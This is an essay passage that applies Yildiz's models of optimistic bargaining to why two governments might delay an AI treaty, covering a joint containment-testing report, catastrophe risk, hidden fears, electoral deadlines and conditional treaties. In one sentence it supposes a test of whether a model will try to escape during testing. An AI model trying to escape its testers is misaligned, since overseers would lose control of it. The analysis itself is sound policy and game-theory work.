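Two governments may delay a treaty if each expects new evidence to prove it right. Suppose a joint testing programme will report next year on whether current methods can contain advanced AI. The vindicated side will then be able to claim 0.8 of the gains from a treaty, leaving 0.2 for the other. Waiting destroys a tenth of the gains. A government that gives itself a probability q of vindication expects

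$$0.9\,[0.8q + 0.2(1 - q)]$$

If each government is 90 percent sure of vindication, each expects about 0.67 from waiting. These expectations add up to 1.33, so no split today satisfies both. Two equally confident governments will wait whenever each is more than about 59 percent sure of vindication.

Suppose instead that both knew the report would change nobody's mind and expected to split the gains equally next year. Each would then expect 0.45 from waiting, so they could agree today.

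*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) studies this incentive in a longer negotiation. Each player initially expects to make most of the offers, but both learn from who actually makes them. Each hopes that events will persuade the other to accept worse terms. The paper proves that both players know from the beginning when they will agree, and that nothing that happens in the meantime changes that date.

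Yildiz's formulas show how much the delay depends on the firmness of beliefs. Suppose each player expects to make 80 percent of the offers and holds that belief as firmly as if it had already seen ten rounds, and each round of waiting reduces the gains by 1 percent. The players settle after eleven rounds, having lost about a tenth of the gains, even though the shares of offers they expect to make still add up to 129 percent. By his measure, their disagreement would not become negligible for 584 rounds. If they had started with the same disagreement but held their beliefs ten times as firmly, they would have agreed immediately.

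The players settle because their learning has slowed, long before their views agree. After eleven rounds, each player's views change so slowly that the other no longer expects persuasion to be worth the wait.

Yildiz argues that players who have lived in the same world may still disagree when a negotiation starts, because general life experience is so varied that it may never bring their beliefs together. The evidence about one negotiation is much narrower and could do so. Dekel and colleagues' objection about learning does not apply here, because Yildiz derives the players' behaviour by eliminating choices that could not be best.

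In the treaty example, both governments are 90 percent sure that next year's report will prove them right, but not every disagreement about AI is like that. Suppose the report would reveal for certain whether racing is dangerous. A government that puts the danger at 20 percent expects a 20 percent chance of being proved right, while a rival that puts it at 1 percent expects a 99 percent chance. Their claims are then 0.29 and 0.71, which add up to just over 1 before rounding. They would still wait, but almost entirely because of the less worried government's confidence. For both to be 90 percent sure, the report would have to settle a question on which even the worried government had a firm opinion, such as whether a certain model will try to escape during testing.

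### When waiting could end in catastrophe

The risk of a catastrophe during the wait does not always persuade two governments to sign now. In the treaty example, suppose government A sees a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe before the report arrives, which would leave it with nothing. Its expected payoff from waiting falls from 0.67 to 0.53. Government B ignores the risk and still expects 0.67. Their expected payoffs add up to 1.20, so they wait.

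This changes if A counts the catastrophe as a serious loss, not just a missed treaty. If the loss equals the whole gain from the treaty, A expects only 0.33 from waiting. The two can then agree today, but B will get two thirds of the gains. With a much larger loss, like the one in the race-or-pause game, A would accept almost any terms.

In his 2003 paper, Yildiz also considered talks that may break down whenever a player rejects an offer, leaving both with nothing. The players disagree about how likely a breakdown is, but not about who will make future offers. He proved that they reach a deal immediately, however much they disagree about that risk and however long the disagreement lasts. A catastrophe during treaty talks would be a breakdown of this kind if both governments assigned it a payoff of zero.

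The governments' disagreement would still determine the terms. If the risk of catastrophe is the only drawback of waiting, and the governments are equally likely to make each offer, then under Yildiz's equations each gets a share in proportion to the risk that the other perceives. Suppose A puts the risk between one offer and the next at 20 percent, and B puts it at 1 percent. A would get about 5 percent of the gains, and B about 95 percent. B can hold out for a better offer because it sees little danger in waiting.

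A worried government therefore has a reason to hide its fear when bargaining over terms, even though it would have to express that fear to persuade its rival. Yildiz expects negotiators with private beliefs to try to look both optimistic and firm, which would add to the delay. So the governments' uncertainty about each other's estimates of the risk could delay a treaty even if disagreement alone does not.

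### Rivals who might come round

Two governments may delay an AI treaty longer if each expects the other to change its mind than if each knows the other never will. One of A's advisers may recommend waiting for an incident that will convince B, while one of B's may recommend waiting for another quiet year to reassure A. Both recommendations can be reasonable given the advisers' priors, but at least one adviser will be disappointed. If both governments gave up hope of persuading each other, they would have less reason to put off a deal they both already prefer to racing.

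This applies only to a deal that both would keep. If B would break a mutual pause, agreeing to one immediately is worthless to A. A would be right to wait for B to change its mind before relying on B's promise, though A might have to race in the meantime. But the two governments could start exchanging incident reports or testing models together now, because B could have reasons to do so even at its current estimate. They would have no reason to delay these smaller agreements if signing them did not weaken either side's position in later talks on a pause.

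A fixed date for new evidence can itself delay agreement. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011) reports that optimistic negotiators facing a nearby deadline wait until the last period before it. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) finds a similar delay before elections. An American presidential election could delay AI talks in this way if each government expected the result to strengthen its bargaining position. The release of a new model could do the same if each expected it to settle the argument in its favour.

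The governments could avoid waiting for the test report by signing a conditional treaty now. Cooperation would start immediately, and the side that the report later proved right would get 0.8 of the gains, leaving 0.2 for the other. If each is 90 percent sure that it will be proved right, each expects 0.74 from this treaty, compared with 0.67 from waiting. The difficulty is that, a year later, one of them would have to accept the smaller share after expecting the larger one.
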